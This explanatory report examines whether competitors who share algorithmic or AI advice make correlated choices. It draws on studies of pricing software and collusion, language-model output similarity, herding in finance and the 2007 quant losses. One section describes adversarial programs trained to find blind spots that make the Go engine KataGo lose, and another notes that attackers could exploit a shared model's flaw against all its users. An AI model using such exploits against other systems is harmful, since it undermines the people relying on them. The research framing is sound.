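Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this in Germany, where stations have to report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Nobody outside the companies knew which stations had bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if it changed in at least two such ways within four weeks. Clark and Ershov (2023), who summarise the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that about 20% of stations met this test and that most of them changed in the summer of 2017.

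Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters helps its stations buy new technology. Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and the wholesale cost, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

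That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station predict demand, because a station with no competitors would also benefit from that. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins in towns with two stations began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software. By then, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. Both findings fit the idea that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

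The study does not establish that sharing one supplier's program caused the rise. Clark and Ershov say that nobody observed which program each station used, so rivals may have had the same one or different ones, and they call for a census of pricing software to find out. The adopting stations were also identified by their behaviour, which some may have changed for other reasons. Such errors would usually make the estimated effect smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced a rise of 40%.

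Petrol stations mostly let the software set the price. The evidence for higher prices is weaker when a person makes the final decision. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people act as firms in groups of three for 25 rounds. Each firm chose how much to produce, and the price was 100 minus the group's total output. In equilibrium each firm makes 24.75 units, but the three would earn the most together if each made 16.5.

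Some participants got no advice. Others got a recommendation calculated from what their rivals had just done, either individually or as one figure for the whole group. The rest got individual recommendations that the researchers had secretly lowered by 8.25 units, the gap between the equilibrium and the most profitable output. By the end, people with the lowered recommendations were producing about 21.5 units each, compared with about 25 for those with unaltered individual advice and 28 for those with no advice. They also earned much more than people with no advice. They earned more than people with unaltered individual advice too, but that difference was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.086).

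The experiment shows that people will partly follow advice that makes all of them richer at their customers' expense. It doesn't show that giving rivals the same advice has this effect, because Rebholz and colleagues left out the case of shared, lowered recommendations to save money. Groups with shared, honest advice finished much like groups with no advice. The experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary advisor would start recommending low output, since the researchers built that in. The sample was only 43 groups across the four conditions, and each group played the game once.

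Hunold and Werner (2025) did test shared advice in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*. Three sellers in a laboratory market each set a price from 1 to 10 every round, and the cheapest took all the customers. An algorithm gave all three the same recommendation. One version recommended the top price of 10, and if anyone charged a different price, it recommended a price of 1 for the next three rounds as a punishment. Average prices were no different from those in markets without advice, but results varied more, and some groups colluded more successfully. Another version responded more mildly, by recommending the lowest price of the previous round. Prices fell below those in markets without advice because sellers kept undercutting the recommendation, which then dropped to match.

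Rebholz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that shared advice can help sellers collude, but it did so only in some groups, not on average. Hunold and Werner found that sellers charged more when the recommended price was higher, by 22% to 57% of the difference between recommendations. That wasn't enough for the average group to collude because only the cheapest seller made any sales, so one participant who ignored the advice could undo its effect for the other two. Lawsuits over software that suggests rents to competing landlords also depend partly on how many landlords accept the suggestions.

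## Do AI models give rival competitors the same advice?

Nobody outside the companies could tell whether rival German petrol stations were using the same pricing program. Language models are easier to check because a researcher can ask many of them the same question and count how often their answers match. In such tests, models from different companies answer more alike than people do, and copies of the same model answer even more alike. It is less clear how much of this similarity carries over to real markets, because rival firms also give their models different data and instructions.

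### Why the answers might match

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing one at random. Suppose a model is asked to name a city and gives Paris a probability of 50%, Tokyo 30% and London 20%. Two users who ask it get the same city 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by raising each one to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Low temperatures favour the most probable answer, and high ones even out the odds.

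| Temperature | Paris | Tokyo | London | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 35% |

A model with a favourite answer isn't necessarily more uniform than its users. If people named these three cities in the same proportions, two people would also match 38% of the time. But after a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it favour a few safe ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models with this extra training gave less varied answers.

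Different companies' models can also favour the same answers. The companies train on much the same public text, and some of that text now comes from other models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) name both as possible reasons for the similarity they found between companies' models in *Artificial Hivemind*, but the cause is uncertain because the companies keep their training methods private.

### How often models make the same mistake

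Two good advisors will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 four-option questions, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a harder set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

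Random picking is a weak comparison, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who both got a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The study doesn't include a figure for people.

Its results on which models agree are more informative. In the group of 71, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. In the group of 349, agreement rose by 6.6 points for models from the same company, 7.6 for models with the same underlying architecture, and 5 for the same gain in accuracy. Rivals who buy top models from different suppliers may therefore still make correlated errors. Part of the effect of accuracy could come from mistakes in the answer key, since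 good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Buyers also can't always tell how different two products are. A model that Google sold and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A firm that checked one model against the other would have learned almost nothing about their mistakes.

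Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked its quarter at random. As with the supplier that screened millions of real applicants, some of this is agreement about who suits the job. The measure of shared error has a similar problem because it compares every model with the same human ratings, so if a human rating was off, all 20 models appear to have made the same mistake.

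A second opinion from another supplier's model helps less than the lower correlation between the models suggests. Suppose two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both accept it with probability pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). If each model errs 10% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both accept the claim 4.2% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Pairing a model with one from another family, which lowers ρ to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. Cutting each model's error rate from 10% to 8% while ρ stays at 0.36 would have about the same effect.

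*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports those two correlations, from a test in which 15 openly available models judged whether claims were true. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was nearly the same for models from different families (8.9%) as for models from the same family (9.8%). With another way of reading the models' judgements, it was slightly higher for different families (8.9%, against 8.4% for the same family). Gorbett and colleagues read these judgements from the models' internal activity, so the figures for written answers could be different.

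### Sameness where no answer is wrong

Firms often ask an assistant for things that have no correct answer, such as a slogan or a product idea. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests like these from real conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 meaning the same. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

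Different AI models sometimes write the same or similar marketing copy. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, a model from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two rival case makers using these models could have published similar advertisements.

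The averages are harder to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, about 61% of pairs scored that high, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers were more alike than a shared request explains, but by much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated questions suggests.

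Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors for time fell into two main groups, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues classified the original answers from 43 models by content, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. The river also appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

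This correction is good, but it doesn't suggest more variety, since answers with one dominant idea are more uniform than answers with two. People might also favour the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. Another study, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

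### When it pays to match and when it pays to differ

A shared favourite answer helps rivals who gain by matching, as when two companies need a common technical standard, but hurts them in a divergence game, where they gain by differing. Ballestero and colleagues tested both situations with the 301 Americans and 16 models described in the opening section. The twelve requests included naming a month, a flower or a positive number. One group of subjects only had to give a valid answer. Another earned a reward only for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third only for giving a different one. People could win a dollar, while the models were only told about a reward. Each model answered every request 50 times under each rule.

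| Chance that two answers match | No reward for either | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models responded to the reward. Asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, but when rewarded for matching, they chose it 78.8% of the time. They were also far better than people at matching. When the aim was to differ, copies of one model still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time.

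Choosing at random would usually avoid that failure. Someone who picks one of the twelve months at random will match a partner only one time in twelve, whatever the partner does. With n options, random choice guarantees an (n − 1)/n chance of a different answer, and no other strategy guarantees a higher one. The models mostly didn't choose at random. Their written reasoning shows that they usually understood the task and looked for an obscure answer, but two copies that look for one in the same way can easily find the same one.

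Models varied widely around the 27% average. When different answers were rewarded, Google's small open model Gemma3-27B still gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Ten of the 16 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each of them matched its copy less often than any of the other six did, and the two groups averaged 17% and 44%. Today's leading models are stronger reasoners, so they may well match less often. Even the best of the 16 models matched its copy almost three times as often as people matched each other.

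Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the answers more varied. Pairing different models worked best, cutting the match rate from 27% to 8%. They also had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. For the 14 models they could still use, this reduced matches between copies of the same model from 26% to 12%, and between different models from 8% to 3%. The models could list plenty of answers, so the matches did not come from a lack of ideas. The random draws were also imperfect, since truly random draws from 12 months, 26 letters and 100 options for everything else would give a match rate of only about 2%.

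Raising the temperature also reduced matches when the game rewarded different choices, but people did better than the models even at the highest settings. Higher temperatures made the models match less often when the game rewarded matching, too. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the match rate in the divergence game by only 2 percentage points, so a firm can't fix the problem just by telling its assistant that a rival uses the same one.

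Personas helped only in part. Ballestero and colleagues told each model to answer as a person with the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of a real participant. This made copies of one model behave more like people, but they still matched much more often than people did in the divergence game, which rewarded different choices. When different models played each other, personas did not improve results in the divergence game, and they made matching harder when matching was the goal.

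In these tests, both copies get the same wording apart from their personas, and neither gets private information. A firm deciding on a price or a product gives its assistant much more information. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when two rivals ask the same question than of how often they will.

### A freight market run by language models

When too many competitors make the same choice, prices and shortages can push some of them towards other options. Experiments that ask a single question leave this out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which 50 shippers each had one load to send every day for 30 days. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chose among 20 trucking companies for them. Each model saw the companies' prices, customer ratings and daily capacities and ranked its top three. The load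 went to the highest-ranked company with room, and was not sent if all three were full.

On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers, depending on the run. The shippers were split evenly among five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, so a carrier with 37 first choices must have appealed to at least four of the five groups. When the set of carriers did not change, the same carrier was the most common first choice for models from all three companies. In one run, that carrier was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, so the advice was sensible for any one shipper but bad for the whole group.

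Capacity limits and price changes then reversed much of the concentration. The three most popular carriers had 79% of first choices on the first day but about 42% by the last week, compared with about 18% under random choice. Full carriers turned loads away, so shippers ended up with their second or third choice. Carriers also changed their prices each day by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, so one with requests for three times its capacity would raise its price by 20%. In one run, the most popular carrier's price hit the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

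Ezaki and colleagues separated the effects of the capacity limit and prices by making prices respond five times more slowly. The favourite carrier lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share. The capacity limit caused most of the spread of customers across carriers, and prices determined how fast it happened. New carriers without ratings also got work by picking up loads that the popular ones turned away. But this correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale and halved the shippers' gain from trade.

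Dividing shippers about equally among the three companies' models did little to reduce concentration. The top three carriers ended with 41% of first choices, compared with 46% when all shippers used OpenAI's model, and the difference could be chance. When each model was used alone, the top three's share was about 43% for OpenAI's model in its original five runs, 51% for Google's and between 25% and 31% for Anthropic's. The mixed market's share was therefore close to the average of the three. Mixing would have lowered concentration further if the models had favoured different carriers.

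Displaying each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better. The top three's final share fell to 29%, and the shippers' gain roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41. The pile-up mostly didn't form, because the figures showed when the favourite was nearly full. The models could make different choices when they had information about what others had done. Many real markets hide that information, whereas the simulation updated its capacity figures throughout the day.

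Ezaki and colleagues had no human shippers to compare with, and people might also have flocked to a cheap, reliable carrier on the first day. Their best comparison is a fixed formula that scored every carrier the same way for every shipper. With all 20 carriers on view, shippers who used the formula could place only 23% of their loads, compared with about 90% for those who used language models, so the models were much less uniform than the formula. The final concentration was similar for all three companies' models when the list had ten carriers or fewer, and Anthropic's model clearly differed only on longer lists.

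### Evidence from financial markets

Prices also respond in financial markets, where millions of small investors now have access to the same assistants. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails*, a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports something similar for ordinary investors in American shares.

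Similar trades among investors who use ChatGPT are weak evidence that its advice made the trades alike, because these investors differ from non-users and both groups react to the same news. One study instead uses unexpected ChatGPT outages, which remove the advice at times unrelated to the stock market. If trades are less alike during an outage, ChatGPT was probably making them alike.

He concludes that generative AI turns the random errors of individual investors, which normally cancel out, into a risk they all share. The effect can be large even if the advice is only slightly similar. Suppose 1,000 investors each misjudge a stock's value by a typical amount of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is off by about 0.32, and adding more investors would barely reduce it.

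Studies of AI outages measure only the influence of advice that people would have received during the outage. *AIDA* (2026) compares a register of 5,868 AI outages with automated trading on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. During outages, traders deployed less new code, but bots already running kept going. If an assistant had given many traders the same strategy a month earlier, an outage would not make their bots any less alike, so such studies probably understate how much AI advice makes traders alike.

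The same data show that some competitors still have advantages when everyone can easily get the same software, as in baseball once every team had analysts. The number of addresses trading on price gaps on Ethereum quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. But the number of traders who exploit other people's pending orders fell, because that business depends on private access to orders and to the firms that assemble transactions.

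Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, seem to find the opposite of He. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated classic experiments on herding, in which each investor has a private clue about an asset's value and can also see earlier investors' choices. Language models relied mostly on their private clue and followed the crowd less than people do. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

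The two results are compatible because herding can happen in two ways. Investors can copy each other, or they can independently follow the same source. Hansen and Lee tested copying and gave each model a different clue, while in He's study everyone shares the same source. A language model could well reduce copying and still push its users in the same direction. Hansen and Lee also found that models would follow the crowd when explicitly told to maximize profit, which is what a trader is likely to ask for.

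### What private data and different instructions change

Private information can make rivals' decisions more varied only if it carries enough weight. Suppose two firms each judge an option by adding a shared model's opinion to their own private evidence, and the firms' evidence is independent. If the opinion and the evidence have the same standard deviation across options, the firms' final judgements have a correlation of 0.5. If the private evidence has twice the standard deviation of the opinion, the correlation is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. If it has half, the correlation is 0.8. Uploading sales records to an assistant therefore does little to make a firm's decisions differ from its rivals' if the records barely change the advice.

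Hansen and Lee's results are encouraging on this point, because the models in their experiments gave private clues a lot of weight. But a company's data are messier than the short, obviously relevant clues in a laboratory game, and rivals in the same industry often have similar data. NFL analysts, for example, study the same few thousand games.

The strongest evidence that instructions matter comes from bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them as buyers or sellers. The agents' deals were, if anything, more varied than those of people who negotiated in person.

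Imas and colleagues then matched each person's agent with many opponents and found that the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The writer mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. A writer's personality and gender helped predict how the agent fared, although the agents had no information about the writers. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in face-to-face bargaining. According to notes on a talk about the study, the agents haggled over cars. Poor instructions set rigid limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones were richer.

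This is good evidence that people with the same tool can get very different results, but weaker evidence that they avoid the problems of a shared advisor. As Ballestero and colleagues point out, a buyer and a seller have opposite goals, so the question of whether their agents should make the same choice never arises. The spread of prices is also weak evidence that the agents used different tactics, because two agents with the same tactics can reach very different prices if one has a higher limit.

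Changing the wording of a request has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests like "Write a metaphor about time" in five ways, such as asking for something original or telling the model to avoid what most language models would write. All five made the answers more varied on measures that compare numerical representations of meaning. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could be chance. Much of the extra variety may have been in the phrasing.

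Different goals vary the advice more than different phrasing does. In the freight market, shippers with different priorities ended up with different carriers, although many had started with the same one. In one run, shippers who cared most about cost paid an average unit price of 0.50 in the last week, while those who cared most about reliability paid 1.48. It took both their instructions and a month of changing prices to separate them. On the first day, with those instructions already in place, 37 of the 50 shippers favoured the same carrier.

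### One assistant for the whole competition

Sports organizations have begun to give every competitor the same assistant. Every team at the 2026 World Cup had Football AI Pro and the same match data, so its answers could differ between teams only because of the questions they asked, the knowledge their staff added, or randomness in the tool.

The bargaining study suggests the assistant may have narrowed the gap between teams less than FIFA hoped. A team with good analysts can ask better questions and notice when an answer is poor. But a country that previously had no analysts probably still gained more than one that already had ten.

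It is hard to measure whether the assistant also made teams play alike. All the teams got it at once, so there was no group without it for comparison, whereas some Korean Go players went without AI while they were in the army. A comparison with the 2022 tournament would mix the assistant's effect with four years of other tactical changes. The most useful evidence would be the log of questions and answers, which would show whether opponents got the same recommendation.

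A tool's design also affects whether rivals end up with the same advice. Microsoft supplies all 32 NFL teams with the same sideline tablets, and in 2025 it added a Copilot assistant that lets coaches filter plays by down and distance or find scoring plays and penalties. A search tool like this finds what a coach asks for and leaves the decision to him, so two coaches who look at the same plays may still draw different conclusions.

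## Does shared advice make a whole field easier to break?

Systemic fragility is the risk that one shock or error harms most of a field at once. For example, a wrong figure in the World Cup teams' shared assistant could have misled all 48 teams. This risk is easy to overlook because the average competitor's failure rate can stay the same.

Suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of making a serious error in a given year. The expected number of errors per year is 0.5 whether or not the errors are linked. If the ten share an advisor and make errors only when it does, all ten make one together in 5% of years. If their errors are independent, all ten make one in the same year about once in ten trillion years.

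A field can often absorb a few failures, for instance when other firms take over the failed firms' customers. The table gives the chance that more firms fail in a year than the field can absorb.

| Failures the field can absorb | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 5% |

A field that can absorb at most one failure is safer if all its firms fail together, because bad years are then rarer. If it can absorb two or more, it is safer when firms make independent errors, and the difference grows quickly as that number rises.

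When firms share errors, a long period without failures is also poor evidence that the field is safe. Ten firms that share an advisor go a decade without a failure 60% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten independent firms.

### Funds that held the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost large sums. Each fund had its own analysts and models, but those models had led them to hold much the same shares, so they lost money together.

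The funds ran market-neutral strategies. Such a fund might buy $100 million of shares its model favours and short $100 million of shares it doesn't, meaning it borrows those shares, sells them and buys them back later. If the whole market falls, the loss on the first group and the gain on the second roughly cancel. The fund makes money when the first group does better than the second.

Funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. It buys the previous day's losers among American shares and shorts the previous day's winners. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% a day in 2007, partly because more money was invested in pursuit of the same profits. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more, but this increased their potential losses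 in the same proportion. If the fund above makes $2 million, it earns 2% on $100 million of its own capital, or 8% on $25 million.

| August 2007 | Simulated return with $100 million of capital | With $25 million of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

A year later, in a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to work out when the trouble began. They think one or more large funds had been closing such positions since July. A burst of selling ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. The sellers may have needed cash to cover losses on mortgage-related investments unrelated to these shares.

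To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it shorted. This pushes down the price of the first group and raises the price of the second, so every fund with a similar portfolio loses on both. Those funds then reach their lenders' limits or their own and close positions too, which pushes prices further in the same directions. From 8 August, the traders who normally buy what others are selling also seem to have pulled back.

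Cutting positions was prudent for each fund, but it deepened the losses of all the others. A fund with the heavier borrowing and $100 at Monday's close has about $85 by Wednesday evening. If it keeps its positions, it falls to $75 on Thursday and recovers to $93 on Friday. If it halves them on Wednesday evening, it ends the week with $89, and if it closes them all on Thursday evening, it ends with $75. Funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

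This could happen even if the funds' advice was sound. The simulated strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week and then resumed its earlier upward trend, as one would expect if the funds had picked reasonable shares but too many had picked the same ones. Khandani and Lo give two reasons for the overlap. The funds separately searched the same historical data and so found the same patterns, and many used standard risk models from the same few suppliers.

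The funds also got no warning from their risk models. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should practically never happen if the models are right. The models relied on past price movements, and funds had never before been so crowded into the same positions. In August 1998, when Russia's default led to the near-collapse of the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007 far more money was in such strategies, and few people knew how much.

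Khandani and Lo call their account tentative, since they never saw the funds' trades and can't name the first seller. At first they assumed insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those directly involved might not have seen the whole picture. But the dates and the Friday rebound are hard to explain without forced selling by funds with similar portfolios.

### A blind spot in strong Go programs

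Go programs provide a clearer case of shared error because researchers can test them as often as they like. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find ways to make KataGo lose. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but this opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo.

A program trained to beat the Go engine KataGo won more than 97% of games against it, even though KataGo was running at settings that make it stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, it still lost 72% of the time. The program wins by playing in an odd way that leads KataGo to misjudge whether a large group of its own stones is safe. Ordinary amateurs beat the program easily.

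The trick also works against other strong programs that the attacking program never trained against, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help. Checking KataGo's suggestions against a rival engine is little protection, since the rival may have the same weakness.

Developers have found the flaw hard to remove. From December 2022, KataGo's training included such positions, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when that version searched very deeply. They also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new opponent won 81% of games against it at a moderate search depth. Training that opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. A program built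 on a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

A professional who studies with KataGo could pick up its misjudgement, and so could his opponents, who use the same program. The danger to professionals seems small, though, because people judge these positions easily and the positions rarely come up unless someone aims for them. Cerioli and colleagues also suggest that top players still secure vulnerable groups earlier than programs do, to keep the game manageable, so the mistake would do them less harm. There is no evidence that any professional has learned it.

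The flaw matters more as a warning for fields where people can't easily check the advice. A Go player can see from the board that the program is wrong, but a loan officer usually can't tell that a credit score is wrong. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) uses the Go result to argue for teams of humans and machines, since their blind spots differ. It also cites work in which a team of varied chess programs did better on puzzles that a single strong program fails to solve.

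### What harder throwing costs pitchers

Shared advice can also do gradual damage, even when no one has made a mistake. Baseball clubs employ their own analysts, and many pitchers also train at private centres, but they have reached much the same conclusion, that pitchers should throw harder and make the ball move more. Average fastball speed rose from 91.3 miles per hour in 2008 to 94.2 in 2024, according to the Associated Press (2024).

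Clubs put pitchers on the injured list 212 times in 2005 and 485 times in 2024. Pitchers' days on the list rose from 13,666 to 32,257, almost entirely because there were more placements, as the average absence stayed at about 65 days. Days lost to elbow injuries tripled.

In December 2024, Major League Baseball published a study of pitcher injuries based on interviews with more than 200 people, including doctors, coaches and former pitchers. Most of them blamed the pursuit of speed and movement, and maximum effort on every pitch, according to the league's summary, *MLB releases report on injuries to pitchers* (2024). Throwing harder increases the strain on a pitcher's elbow, but Glenn Fleisig, an injury researcher who advises the league, said the survey "does not prove what the issues are". Pitch speed and injuries rose together, but other things changed over the same period. A decade earlier,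 Fleisig had concluded from his research that year-round pitching by young players was mostly to blame.

If the experts are right, pitchers are in a bad equilibrium, because one who eases off on his own gives up more hits and may lose his job. One former player told the researchers that if a pitcher doesn't spend the winter improving his pitches, "guys are passing you by". When every pitcher throws harder, clubs as a group win no more games, but every pitcher's elbow still takes the extra strain. theScore's *MLB pitching-injury study knows the causes, but solutions may be elusive* notes that pitchers who work to throw harder are rewarded with success on the mound. Spectators may lose too, since the league's report, as quoted by Sports Illustrated, describes the strikeouts and constant pitching changes as unattractive to fans.

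The pitchers' case differs from the quantitative funds' because pitchers get hurt at different times. In the ten-firm example, this would be like raising each firm's chance of failure from 5% to 10% while keeping the failures independent. Clubs can replace an injured pitcher as long as healthy ones are available. But young players now copy the professionals. At one leading showcase for amateurs, three pitchers threw 95 miles per hour or more in 2018, and 36 did in 2024. Among players drafted in the first ten rounds, the number who had already had elbow reconstruction rose from 4 in 2005 to 35 in 2024. Clubs will find it harder to avoid the problem by recruiting if most recruits have trained the same way.

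More recent figures don't fit well with the idea that faster pitching leads to more injuries. Fastballs have continued to speed up and averaged 94.6 miles per hour partway through the 2026 season, according to *The hidden reason why velocity levels keep rising*. Yet players of all positions lost about as many days to injury in 2025 as in 2021. The total was 43,513 days in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Dodgers lost most days to injuries in MLB this season*, and 44,372 in 2025, according to the Associated Press (2025).

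Placements fell from 983 to 826 over the same years, but part of the drop may be due to a 2022 rule that raised a pitcher's minimum stay on the list from 10 days to 15, which makes it less convenient for clubs to use for minor complaints. Injuries have also shifted towards the spring. Between 2017 and 2024, pitcher placements up to opening day nearly doubled, from 61 to 112, while those during the season rose from 303 to 352. Some of the people the league interviewed blame winter training aimed at gaining speed.

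### Alternatives that nobody tries

If every competitor stops trying the alternatives to the recommended choice, the field will have no recent results for those alternatives, and no one will be able to tell when the advice has gone out of date.

Suppose ten teams each face the same type of decision 100 times a season. Tactic A succeeds 60% of the time and tactic B 50%, so everyone chooses A. Then a rule change raises B's success rate to 75%. If nobody tries B, the records still show A succeeding 60% of the time, and each team misses out on 15 successes a season.

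If every team had tried B five times a season, each would have lost half a success a year before the change. Afterwards, the ten teams' 50 attempts would usually reveal the improvement within one season, while a team that could see only its own five attempts would need about seven seasons. Experiments are therefore much more useful when rivals can see the results, but then each team would rather let the others run them.

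A field can stop experimenting without a shared advisor. The NFL came close before it took up analytics, when coaches, out of habit, went for it on fourth down too rarely for Romer to measure how well it worked. Advice can even restart the experiments, as it eventually did there.

In most sports, some competitors try the alternatives anyway. Teams that are losing late in a game take risks, and a few NBA teams still shoot far fewer threes than the rest. Mistakes are harder to discover in hiring. The supplier pymetrics trained its models on people who already had the job, so a good worker whom every model rejects never gets to show that the models were wrong. The same is true of a borrower whom every lender turns down. There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. It consists mostly of reasoning like this and the way Go programs learn, and there is no documented case of a whole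 field following outdated advice because everyone shared it.

### Warnings about AI in finance

Banks and funds are starting to use AI agents, which act on their own as well as give advice. Most of the work on how this could affect financial stability consists of models and warnings, with little evidence of actual harm.

The most detailed model is in Nagaraj and Lee (2026), *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. They consider a large group of agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose system that one developer trains and others adapt. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that adding agents doesn't reduce it below a certain level.

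If ten firms make independent errors, an average of about 23% of them fail in the worst 5% of years. With 1,000 firms, the figure is only about 6%, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. If all the firms share one error, 100% of them fail in the worst 5% of years, whether there are ten or 1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee add that agents may also react to each other. Suppose each agent's chance of doing harm is 5% plus half the average chance among the others. The average chance x then satisfies x = 5% + x/2, so it is 10%, twice what it would be if the agents ignored each other. If agents follow each other more closely in a crisis, the chance of harm rises when harm matters most. Attackers add to the risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared model once can use it against all the model's users.

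The paper concludes that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that only limits on shared dependence, set in advance, can. This conclusion is stronger than the model justifies. It depends heavily on the assumption that, when harm can't be undone, no review can catch the action in time. A bank that delays every large payment for an hour so that a person can look at it may well catch some mistakes. The paper's numbers are also illustrative, and it describes fitting the model to real data as the main unsolved problem.

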